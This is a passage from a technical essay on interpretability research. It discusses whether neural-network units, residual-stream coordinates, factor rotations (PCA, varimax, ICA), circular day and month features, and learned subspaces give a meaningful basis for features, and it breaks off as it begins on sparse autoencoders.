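Units can also be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable directions in a layer. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) clustered the activation vectors from an early, 256-unit layer of an image classifier and used the cluster centres as directions. By an automated measure of visual similarity, the top five images for these directions resembled one another more than the top five for the units did,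 whether there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. The comparison somewhat favours clustering, which groups images whose activations are already similar, but it gives no support to the idea that units are the most interpretable directions.

### Large coordinates in the residual stream

The residual stream is harder to explain by the nonlinearity alone, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it directly. Yet Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers can be up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, their contributions would be spread over all the coordinates.

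Anthropic looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded a threshold of 6 at least once in the test data. A second measure, *kurtosis*, needs no threshold. For entries with an average of zero, it is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square. Normally distributed values, which one would expect if every feature had a random direction, have a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single nonzero entry out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of about 1,280. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

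The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time:

- *Normalisation.* LayerNorm treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has only one gain for all coordinates. The model performed equally well, but its large coordinates remained.
- *Rounding.* Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss, so the finished model did not depend on this.
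- *A different basis for the stream.* They trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and all the layers. It performed as well as before and had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream. In the rotated coordinates where the layers did their computations, however, the large values reappeared.
- *A different basis for every layer.* When each reading and writing step had its own random rotation, performance was again unchanged and the large values almost disappeared.

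The large coordinates are therefore not necessary for good performance. They seem to emerge when all layers share the same coordinates during training. The main remaining possible cause was *Adam*, the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size, so its steps depend on the basis. For a gradient of (5, 0), its first step points along (1, 0). Rotating the gradient by 53 degrees gives (3, 4), but Adam's first step then points along (1, 1) instead of the rotated direction, (0.6, 0.8). Plain gradient descent follows the gradient, so its steps rotate with it.

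Anthropic did not show conclusively that Adam causes the privileged basis. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum, which has no preferred basis. With Adam, kurtosis rose more than 100 above its normal value of 3. With gradient descent it stayed at about 3, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam was the cause in that model, but a single small model can't show that Adam is the only cause in large ones.

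A coordinate can also be large without representing a feature. High kurtosis shows that the axes differ from random directions, but not which concepts they represent. It may also reflect only a small part of the stream, since only 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates are unusual and the rest could use directions that don't line up with the axes. This would help reconcile the Adam result with McCann's finding that different training runs of Pythia matched much better after a rotation.

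### Moving the nonlinearity to other directions

A more direct test of the activation function's role is to change which directions it acts on. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Instead of applying the usual function to each unit, Bird applied the squashing function tanh along a chosen set of directions, most of which were not unit axes. One model had 24 units and 48 chosen directions.

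The method then measures where the activation vectors point. It centres a cone on one of the chosen directions, reaching about 26 degrees to either side, and turns the cone towards another chosen direction through the plane that contains both. At each angle, it records the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone. If activations cluster around the chosen directions, the fraction rises whenever the cone passes one of them. Bird repeats this for every pair of directions.

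Before training, few vectors fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the fraction rose and fell as the cone turned, peaking at the directions of the new activation function. Vectors clustered around the unit axes only when the function acted along them. Adam can't explain this result, because Bird trained the networks with gradient descent and momentum. The measurements came from a layer before the function was applied, so the function didn't directly push the measured activations towards its directions. Training must have produced the alignment through the encoder's weights.

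This is the best evidence here that the nonlinearity causes the alignment, at least in small autoencoders. But in some planes, the fraction inside the cone varied by around 90% of the whole dataset. A direction that almost every image lies near can hardly represent one kind of image, though the vectors' lengths along it might still carry information. Bird accepts that clustering of the whole dataset suggests a code with one concept per direction but does not establish it. Testing that would require examining the activations for each concept separately.

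Robinson and Bonner (2025) found in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* that individual units can be special without an elementwise nonlinearity. They predicted one person's brain scans from the activations of image models, kept only the units with the largest weights, and fitted the prediction again. If the prediction depends mostly on a few units, the refitted version should be more accurate with the original units than with randomly rotated ones. This was true in some vision transformers, at layer outputs with no elementwise nonlinearity. The effect also varied with the training method among models with the same architecture. So training can make units special where the architecture doesn't. This fits the Adam experiments, although Robinson and Bonner did not vary the optimiser.

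### Rotations against the output vocabulary

The residual stream also has reference directions unrelated to its coordinate axes. The last step, the *unembedding*, uses these directions to score each possible next token. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, studied how the rest of a language model's activity lies relative to them, using a 12-layer transformer with 768 dimensions.

Oskin converted the outputs of the attention heads into token scores and found that they lay at 75 to 96 degrees to the final prediction at every layer. To test whether these angles mattered, Oskin took the vectors that attention averages across tokens and rotated them 10 degrees towards the prediction directions. This increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. Oskin's explanation is that attention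 would blur together the predictions for different tokens if it mixed information along those directions.

The choice of directions within this intermediate activity seems to matter much less. Oskin inserted a fixed rotation between the earlier and later parts of the network before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. Two ordinary models trained from different random seeds also represented concepts in almost unrelated directions, even after Oskin aligned their output directions. In another experiment, the training loss favored a randomly chosen basis in the intermediate layers, and the models adopted it without performing worse. Oskin calls this freedom a "free gauge", a choice of coordinates that the task does not fix.

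Oskin's description of the intermediate activity as lying where the unembedding discards it is too strong. The 50,257 token vectors almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, so any change to the final activations alters some token's score, even a change at right angles to the present prediction. The averages also leave out training runs that failed, including four of the nine ordinary ones. Even so, the experiments suggest that the output can fix some directions in the stream while leaving others largely unconstrained.

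### Do separately trained networks develop the same units?

If the nonlinearity makes unit axes special, different networks might develop similar units, though possibly in a different order. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this without interpreting any unit. They matched the units of two image classifiers as well as possible and averaged the correlations between matched units. If the networks have different numbers of units, one unit can be partly matched to several others. They then gradually rotated one network's activations and matched the units again.

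The match was best in the original coordinates and worsened as the rotation increased. This happened in early and late layers, between training runs with different random seeds, between two architectures, and between networks trained on different image collections. The units were similar but far from identical. Comparisons based on distances, such as Laakso and Cottrell's, would not detect the effect.

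Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* when such a match must occur. Suppose one affine map converts the values entering the nonlinearity in network A into the corresponding values in B for every input, and another does the same at the next layer. Call a ReLU unit *used* if the inputs take it both above and below zero and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Every used unit in A must then match its own unit in B, up to scale. The next layer's values bend wherever a used unit crosses zero, and an affine map cannot remove a bend, so a unit in B must cross zero for exactly the same inputs.

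The theorem does not cover the two-unit layer with the added constant, because that layer's values never go below zero and so its units are not used in the theorem's sense. The number of units that must match depends on how many the task requires. If a layer has 1,000 units but 100 used ones would be enough, the theorem guarantees a match for only 10% of them. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of the theorem. A second theorem extends the agreement from the last layer back through the earlier ones if both networks are minimal solutions to a hard enough task. Trained networks are often larger than their tasks require, so these guarantees may be weak in practice.

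Matching axes may also help a network perform its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective that made the units of one layer either more or less similar to those of a reference network. At every layer, the networks trained to be more similar were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But the similarity measure depends on the whole geometry of the activations as well as the axes. Training for less similarity could have damaged that geometry, so the accuracy gap does not isolate the effect of the axes.

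In brains, rotating a code can increase the total activity it requires, because firing rates cannot be negative. Suppose two neurons respond to two stimuli with rates (10, 0) and (0, 10), for a total of 20. Rotating this code by 53 degrees gives (6, 8) and (−8, 6). The first neuron then needs a baseline of 8 to avoid the negative rate, which brings the total to 28. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* reports that the code recorded in the mouse visual cortex had less total activity than other codes with the same similarities between responses.

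In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that axes are consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks, and between the two when both process the same kind of stimulus. They also found that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring. The units are therefore unlikely to be an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but consistent units need not represent concepts that people would name. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no obvious meaning but are still important for performance.

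### From privileged axes to features

In the original two-unit layer, without the added constant, ReLU leaves praise at (2,0) or (0,2) but maps every complaint to (0,0). One unit then detects past praise and the other present praise, and their axes are privileged. If a privileged basis determined which directions are features, these two would be features and sentiment would not.

But the sum of the units is 2 for praise and 0 for complaints. If the next layer uses only this sum, it responds to sentiment and ignores the difference between the two units. If it uses each unit separately, it can treat past and present praise differently. The nonlinearity is the same in both cases, so we have to check the later weights to see which distinction the network uses.

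A privileged basis is therefore a good reason to examine individual units first, and it means that not every rotation of a ReLU layer describes equally well how the layer computes. Features can still combine several units, as in superposition. A privileged basis is even less of a guide in the residual stream, because the axes there result from training with Adam and the network's computation doesn't require them.

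## Which basis of a subspace is the right one, if any?

Suppose we know that a layer stores sentiment and tense in a plane, and that neither the architecture nor training gives any axis in the plane a special role. We still have to choose two directions to describe the plane. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1930s, when they tried to infer a few mental abilities from many test scores. The criteria they and later statisticians proposed are still the main ways to choose a basis from the activations alone.

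### Rotating factors without changing the fit

*Factor analysis* models many measured variables as weighted sums of a few hidden *factors*. The weights are the *loadings*. If *x* lists the measurements and *f* the factors, the model is

*x* = Λ*f* + *e*,

where Λ is the matrix of loadings and *e* is noise. For any rotation *R*, (Λ*R*)(*R*ᵀ*f*) = Λ*f*. We can therefore replace the loadings with Λ*R* and the factors with *R*ᵀ*f*, and the model fits the data exactly as well as before. Statisticians call this *rotational indeterminacy*.

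Suppose an exam has two verbal questions and two arithmetic questions. One analyst explains the scores by verbal ability *v* and numerical ability *m*, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Another uses general ability, *g* = (*v* + *m*)/√2, and relative verbal strength, *c* = (*v* − *m*)/√2.

| Questions | Loading on *v* | Loading on *m* | Loading on *g* | Loading on *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
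| Verbal | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Both analysts predict the same scores for every student, but only one believes in general ability. The two-unit layer has the same form. Its factors are sentiment and tense, and the loadings are (1,1) for unit 1 and (1,−1) for unit 2.

Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, point out that textbooks still report this result but recommend rotation anyway, because rotated factors are often easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that rotating is sound because real factors are often not Gaussian, and the data then contain evidence about the rotation.

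### Choosing by variance

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) first finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. If the four sentence types are equally common, each unit of the two-unit layer has a variance of 2 and the covariance between the units is 0. This makes the variance 2 in every direction of the plane, so no single direction has the greatest variance. A PCA program will still return two axes, but they will depend on rounding errors or small sampling variations.

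When the variances are unequal, PCA picks out a single basis. If tense moved the activations half as far, by multiples of (½, −½), the variance would be 2 along the sentiment axis and ½ along the tense axis, and PCA would find both axes. But it would find the unit axes if we restored the original lengths and gave sentiment and tense the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example. Unit 1 would then have a variance of 3 and unit 2 a variance of 1. A different mix of sentences can therefore change which basis PCA finds, even if the network stays the same.

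Oskin's experiment gives another reason not to read much into principal components. Oskin got small models to adopt a randomly chosen basis by adding a training penalty on correlations between coordinates in that basis. PCA finds a basis in which the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the penalty in effect set the models' principal axes. At least in these models, then, the principal axes can be almost anything without affecting how well the model works.

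### Simple structure

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that gives the factor matrix as many zeros as possible, which he called *simple structure*. In the exam, this criterion favours verbal and numerical ability as factors over general ability. Thurstone later wrote that he had not expected statisticians to protest so strongly against "so simple and plausible an idea".

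He rotated factors by hand and checked the result by plotting them in pairs. In a convincing plot, most points lie in two streaks that radiate from the origin, many are near the origin, and few are anywhere else. If the points fill a disc evenly, no choice of axes is convincing.

*Varimax*, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, turns this into a calculation. It looks for the rotation that maximises

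*V* = Σ [mean(*y*⁴) − mean(*y*²)²],

where *y* is one rotated coordinate and the sum runs over all of them. Each term is the variance of a squared coordinate, so *V* is large when coordinates are either near zero or far from it.

In the two-unit layer, unit 1 takes the values 2, 0, 0 and −2. Its square is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the square has a variance of 4. Unit 2 contributes the same, so *V* is 8. Along the sentiment and tense directions, scaled to length one, every coordinate is √2 or −√2, so its square is always 2 and *V* is 0. For axes at an angle *θ* to the units, *V* = 8cos²(2*θ*). Varimax therefore selects the units, where *V* is largest, and *V* is smallest along the sentiment and tense directions.

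This is consistent with Rohe and Zeng's theorem that varimax, given unlimited data, recovers the factors up to order and sign if they are independent and *leptokurtic*, meaning that their kurtosis is above the Gaussian value of 3. A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, so the theorem does not cover it. Some sign of the problem would have been visible in Thurstone's plot, where the four states lie on two streaks but none is near the origin.

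Many concepts are absent from most inputs, which makes the assumption more plausible for them. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic if its kurtosis exists. They applied varimax to a table showing which of 102,660 words occurred in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the eight leading principal components showed radial streaks at various angles, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

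However, the theorem does not specify how much data is needed when the kurtosis is only slightly above 3 or there are many factors. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) shows that varimax can fail in such cases. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) presents a method that computes the rotation one axis at a time, but it still assumes leptokurtic factors. A layer of a language model may well represent many concepts, including some that are far from leptokurtic.

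### Statistical independence

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for coordinates that are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Comon (1994) explains in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* that PCA can impose independence only up to the second order, which covers only variances and covariances.

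The two units are uncorrelated but not independent, since unit 2 must be 0 whenever unit 1 is 2 or −2. Their mutual information, which measures this dependence, is 1 bit. For sentiment and tense it is 0. For almost any other pair of perpendicular axes it is 2 bits, because each coordinate then takes a different value in each of the four states and so determines the other. The independence criterion therefore selects sentiment and tense.

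Many ICA algorithms use the *excess kurtosis*, which is the kurtosis minus 3, instead of measuring mutual information directly. If *s* and *t* are independent and have the same variance, the excess kurtosis of cos(*φ*)*s* + sin(*φ*)*t* is

cos⁴(*φ*)*κ*ₛ + sin⁴(*φ*)*κ*ₜ,

where *κ*ₛ and *κ*ₜ are the excess kurtoses of *s* and *t*. Mixing brings it closer to zero, the Gaussian value. In our layer, it is −2 for sentiment and tense but only −1 for the units, which mix them equally. An ICA algorithm that looks for the largest distance from zero therefore finds sentiment and tense. Varimax looks for the largest signed value, and since −1 is greater than −2, it finds the units.

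### Why Gaussian sources cannot be recovered

Suppose sentiment and tense were independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1 instead of always being +1 or −1. Their joint density would be

(1/2π) exp(−(*s*² + *t*²)/2).

The joint density of *s* and *t* depends only on *s*² + *t*², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. Every pair of perpendicular axes through the origin therefore gives two independent Gaussian variables, and no amount of data could provide evidence for one pair over another.

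Maxwell's theorem, which Rohe and Zeng use to explain why factor rotation can work, states that this happens only with Gaussians. If *s* and *t* are independent and their joint density depends only on *s*² + *t*², then

log *p*(*s*) + log *q*(*t*) = *F*(*s*² + *t*²)

for some function *F*. A function of one number can split into separate terms for *s*² and *t*² in this way only if it is a straight line (assuming that it is continuous). So log *p*(*s*) is a constant minus a multiple of *s*², which is the logarithm of a Gaussian density.

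ICA has a more general guarantee. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states the standard result that, with no more sources than measurements, the mixing can be recovered up to the order and scale of the sources if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2015) notes that Comon proved this using the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. According to that theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian.

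Suppose there are two independent sources, *s* and *t*, where *s* is non-Gaussian, and that *y*₁ = *as* + *bt* and *y*₂ = *cs* + *dt* are also independent. Then *s* can't appear in both sums. Say *c* = 0, so that *y*₂ = *dt*, where *d* is not zero because the map is invertible. The covariance of *y*₁ and *y*₂ is then *bd* Var(*t*), which must be 0, so *b* = 0. Each *y* is therefore a rescaled source. The argument works even if *t* is Gaussian, which is why one source can be Gaussian. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) describes the assumption that sources are not Gaussian as the fundamental difference between ICA and classical methods.

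Unlike PCA and varimax, ICA also does not depend on an inner product. In the rewritten two-unit layer, the readouts for sentiment and tense are still independent, and by the theorem no other pair of combinations is, apart from rescaled copies. ICA would therefore find the same two concepts after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem recovers the hidden variables behind a dataset only up to a linear map. ICA could remove the remaining ambiguity if those variables were independent and at most one of them was Gaussian, but their theorem does not assume this.

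The main weakness of ICA is that real concepts are rarely independent. If sentiment and tense have a correlation of 0.5, as before, they share 0.19 bits of information, still less than the 0.81 bits the units share. But most ICA algorithms first make the coordinates uncorrelated and then only rotate them, so they cannot return two correlated concepts. If such an algorithm maximises the total squared excess kurtosis, it returns sentiment minus 0.27 times tense, and tense minus 0.27 times sentiment. These are close to the right answers, and the error arises only because sentiment and tense are correlated in the chosen sentences.

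### Two interpretable answers

Another option is to choose the basis in which activations are sparsest. A common measure of sparsity is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which penalises having several active at once. In every state of the two-unit layer, this sum is 2 in the basis of units and √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83 in the basis of sentiment and tense. Sparsity therefore selects the units, as varimax did.

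| Criterion | What the method looks for | When it can be trusted | Result for the two-unit layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (PCA) | Perpendicular directions of greatest variance | Concepts are uncorrelated, perpendicular and unequal in variance | A tie, with a variance of 2 in every direction |
| Simple structure (varimax) | The greatest variance of squared coordinates | Concepts are independent and leptokurtic | The units, 8 against 0 |
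| Independence (ICA) | Coordinates that share no information | Concepts are independent and at most one is Gaussian | Sentiment and tense, 0 bits against 1 |
| Sparsity | The smallest sum of absolute coordinates | Few concepts are active at once | The units, 2 against 2.83 |
| Labels | The best prediction of a label | The label names a concept the network has | Whichever concept someone labelled |
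| Effect on the output | Directions that change the output | The tested outputs are the relevant ones | Depends on the later layers |

Both results make sense. They follow from the earlier choice between sparsity and independent variation, and nothing in the activations makes either criterion better.

The conflict depends on how often the concepts occur. Suppose the two concepts are still independent and have the same directions, (1,1) and (1,−1), but each has a value of 1 in 10% of inputs and 0 in the rest. Most activations are then at the origin, and the rest usually lie along one of the two concept directions. The average sum of absolute coordinates is 0.38 along the units and 0.28 along the concept directions, and each concept has a kurtosis of 8.1. Sparsity, varimax and independence now all select the concept directions.

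As the concepts become more common, the criteria stop agreeing. Varimax, applied to activations with their average subtracted, switches to the units once each concept is present in more than about 21% of inputs, and the sparsity criterion switches at about 59%. We can therefore be more confident in a sparse basis for concepts that are usually absent, such as a particular city, than for properties that nearly every sentence has, such as tense. The same trade-off affects sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries have more elements than the layer has dimensions.

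Labels settle the choice only because someone has already chosen the concept. In the two-unit layer, sentiment labels again give the readout (½, ½). If we instead label past praise as 1 and everything else as 0, a least-squares fit gives the direction (¼, 0), along unit 1, plus a constant. Both fits are correct for their labels. Measuring the effect on the output depends less on our choice of concepts, because it tests which differences the later layers respond to, but it requires interventions.

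### Seven days on a circle

Unlike the cases so far, which had a correct pair of axes to find, some concepts may use a whole plane that has no natural axes. Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. In every direction through the centre, the variance is ½ and the average fourth power is ⅜, so PCA, varimax and kurtosis all score every rotation of the axes equally. The sum of absolute coordinates varies as the axes rotate, but only by about half of one percent.

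The four states of the two-unit layer also lie on a circle, of radius 2. But with four points, the fourth powers depend on the direction, so varimax and ICA could choose between axes there. More importantly, the four points combine two independent properties, whereas the day of the week does not split into a horizontal property and a vertical one. Rotating the axes by one-seventh of a turn only changes which day is at angle zero.

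Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature is multi-dimensional in this sense. They call a feature *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

1. *Separable*: *a* and *b* are independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Latitude and longitude are their example.
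2. *Mixture*: the distribution consists of two parts that do not overlap, and in one of them *b* is always zero. Their example is breeds of dog where each breed has its own axis.

A feature is *irreducible* if no combination of rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. This definition excludes groups of distinct properties that often occur together and groups of alternatives that occur only one at a time.

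The two-unit layer meets both conditions. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates are sentiment and tense, which are independent. Without rotation, unit 2 is zero in half the states and unit 1 is zero in the other half. By this definition, the plane does not contain a true two-dimensional feature, but it gives no reason to prefer sentiment and tense to the units.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* across all rotations. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

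The separability index considers only rotations, so it depends on the inner product. It is 0 in the original two-unit layer and half a bit in the sheared version, although both compute the same outputs. This is less of a problem in the residual stream, where the changes of coordinates that the architecture allows are roughly the rotations.

### What the experiments on days and months found

To find candidate multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped dictionary elements that pointed in similar directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes these formed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. In Mistral, they found circles for days and months.

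In the plane that showed the days most clearly in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 47.5%. That mixture index is lower than for typical groups, but it still means that nearly half of the points lie close to a single line. The two-unit layer would score 0 bits and 50%, so it differs from the days almost entirely in the separability index. When Engels and colleagues combined the two scores, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th of 1,000 groups. One circle dropped to 105th when the scores were combined differently.

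To test whether models use the circles, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday, or what month is four months from January. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama answered 29. Of the 144 questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so its circles are not evidence that it can calculate with them.

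The intervention worked as follows:

1. Take the activations at the word for the starting day, and reduce them to their five leading principal components.
2. Train a linear probe that sends each day, numbered *α*, to the point (cos(2π*α*/7), sin(2π*α*/7)).
3. Move the activations to another day's point on the circle.
4. Replace everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions.

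In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation vector with the one for the other day. The plane was therefore nearly sufficient to determine the starting day. Intervening on the plane usually had more effect than replacing all five components, but the comparison is not quite fair, because replacing the components left the rest of the vector intact, and the model could still use any information there about the original day.

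At Mistral's fifth layer, Engels and colleagues also moved the activations to points inside and outside the circle, trying 100 angles and radii of up to 2. They concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. This is good evidence that the plane works as a unit for this task, since the angle depends on both coordinates.

At the eighth layer, the plane from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as one found with labels. It shifted the average difference between the scores of the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the labelled probe. Applied at the sixth layer, the same two probes gave −2.32 and 0.03, so the autoencoder's plane was much more stable across layers. But a stable plane does not imply stable directions within it. When Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders with ten elements on an artificial circle, two runs reached almost the same sparsity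 loss, 1.27 and 1.28. The elements spread out around the circle, and the paper concludes that there is no canonical choice of directions.

They also admit that they found few interpretable examples beyond these, and that their definition is purely statistical. In an appendix they consider an alternative based on the model's computation, in which a subspace is reducible if it can be split without changing the model's answers on a chosen set of prompts. They did not adopt it because someone would first have to choose the prompts.

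### A manifold of rays

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah responds to the work on circles by separating two claims that earlier papers had combined, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly, in his sense, if they combine by addition and become stronger as their vectors get longer. He considers the claim about linearity much deeper, and a circular feature can satisfy it.

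In this account, each point on the circle lies on a *ray* from the origin. Moving outwards along the ray for Tuesday makes "Tuesday" stronger, and moving to another ray changes the meaning. This fits the clusters that Engels and colleagues found. The clusters' first principal component usually measured intensity, and the circle appeared in the second and third, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

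The rays explain why probing and steering can still work for a single day. A probe for Tuesday needs only one direction, and adding the vector for Tuesday can make the model behave as though the day were Tuesday. But Olah notes that these rays are not privileged, and that counting each one as a feature would give infinitely many features. He leaves open whether some set of one-dimensional features is especially natural for describing the whole shape.

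It is also unclear when something counts as one multi-dimensional feature rather than several features that occur together. Olah suggests looking for continuity, for example whether midnight on Tuesday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tested something similar at the thirtieth layer of Mistral. The points for "very early" on each day shifted towards the previous day, and the points for "very late" shifted towards the next. A single "late" direction could not explain this, because the direction from Monday to Tuesday on the circle differs from the direction from Thursday to Friday.

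Curved representations also arise outside the calendar. Reizinger and colleagues note that a straight line cannot capture the topology of properties such as an object's pose, so a network has to place them on a curved surface within a linear subspace. The cosines and sines it uses can depend on the object's symmetries. In such cases the natural coordinate may be an angle, which no linear readout can recover over the whole circle. Olah warns that a circle that looks clean in the leading principal components may extend into further dimensions, because the model may have to separate neighbouring points more than a flat circle allows. Apparent noise in those dimensions may therefore be part of the representation.

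Even if a plane has no right basis, it can contain a right direction for a particular use. Suppose a later layer only has to distinguish weekends from weekdays. It could use the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday, which would be a sensible weekend direction even though it has no special role in the representation of days.

### Searching for subspaces instead of directions

If some concepts need several dimensions, we can look for independent subspaces instead of independent directions. *Independent subspace analysis*, an extension of ICA, allows any dependence within a group of coordinates but none between groups. Mixing the coordinates inside a group in any invertible way leaves the groups independent, so the method does not determine a basis for any group's subspace.

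Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, apply a similar idea to language models. They assume that features come in groups in which only one member can be active at a time, such as "Alice" and "Bob" when only one person can be the subject of a sentence. The members of a group can therefore share a small subspace. Features from different groups can be active together, so the groups need nearly perpendicular subspaces.

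The first test used a small network that had to store 40 artificial features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, each feature was at right angles to every feature in the other group, and each group occupied five dimensions.

Their method, *neighbour distance minimisation*, looks for such groups without being given the features. Imagine a three-dimensional space in which one group has three directions in the horizontal plane and another has two directions along the vertical axis. Each data point is the sum of one vector from each group. If we project the points onto the horizontal plane, they fall on three lines, and each point has a close neighbour. If we project them onto a vertical plane, the groups mix and the points spread out, so their nearest neighbours are farther away. The method therefore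 rotates the space until the average distance to the nearest neighbour, summed over all subspaces, is as small as possible.

Huang and Hahn also interpret their method in terms of information. Short distances between neighbours suggest low entropy. Since a rotation does not change the entropy of the whole space, reducing the entropy of the parts also reduces the dependence between them. On the two-unit layer, minimising entropy would favour sentiment and tense, at 1 bit each, over the units, at 1.5 bits each. To choose subspace sizes, the method starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges any two that still share too much information.

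They tested the subspaces on five pieces of information that GPT-2 uses in circuits known from earlier research, such as the previous word or the last two digits of a year. For each one, they replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from an input where that information was different. If the information lies in a single subspace, only one replacement should have a large effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and near 1 when one subspace has nearly all of the effect.

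Huang and Hahn's method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of sparse autoencoder features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for random subspaces. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they report the settings that did best on these tests. In two of the five tests, the clusters of autoencoder features scored higher than their method before they adjusted the effects for the size or variance of the subspaces. Still, it is striking that a method using only distances between activations can match variables from known circuits at all.

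Experiments on a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, used prompts stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked for the field of his prize. The model followed the false statement about 60% of the time. Replacing the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from prompts about an invented person made the model follow the statement every time, because it no longer recalled the real answer. A separate 64-dimensional subspace was important for copying the answer from the prompt. The result supports the view that the two subspaces have different functions, but it doesn't show exactly what each one represents, because the detailed circuits in this model are unknown.

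The method determines nothing about the axes inside a subspace, because any rotation within the subspace leaves all the distances, and therefore the objective, unchanged. The axes of the 256-dimensional subspace can be rotated in 32,640 independent ways. Huang and Hahn don't need to choose particular axes to interpret an activation, because they compare its projection into the subspace with other projections by cosine similarity, which these rotations also preserve. They think of each subspace as a variable and the activations in it as its values.

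This works if each subspace holds one variable. But their smallest starting subspaces have 32 dimensions, and they expect variables with few values, such as sentiment, to need far fewer. If sentiment and tense ended up in the same 32-dimensional subspace, we would again have to choose between that pair of variables and their two mixtures, and the distances could not help.

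## Do sparse dictionaries recover one definite set of features?

The methods so far look for at most as many directions as a layer has units. If the layer stores more features than that, in superposition, no basis can give each feature its own direction. Researchers then look for a *dictionary*, a list of more directions than the layer has dimensions, and try to rebuild each activation vector from a few of these directions, called *elements*. With so many elements, there are infinitely many ways to write a vector. The question is whether using only a few at a time leaves just one way.

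### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an *encoder*, which turns an activation vector *h* into one coefficient per element, and a *decoder*, which adds up the elements in those proportions:

*z* = *σ*(*Eh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

The columns of *D* are the dictionary elements, and *z* is the *code* for *h*. The function *σ*, often a ReLU, sets most coefficients to zero. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

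‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z*ᵢ|,

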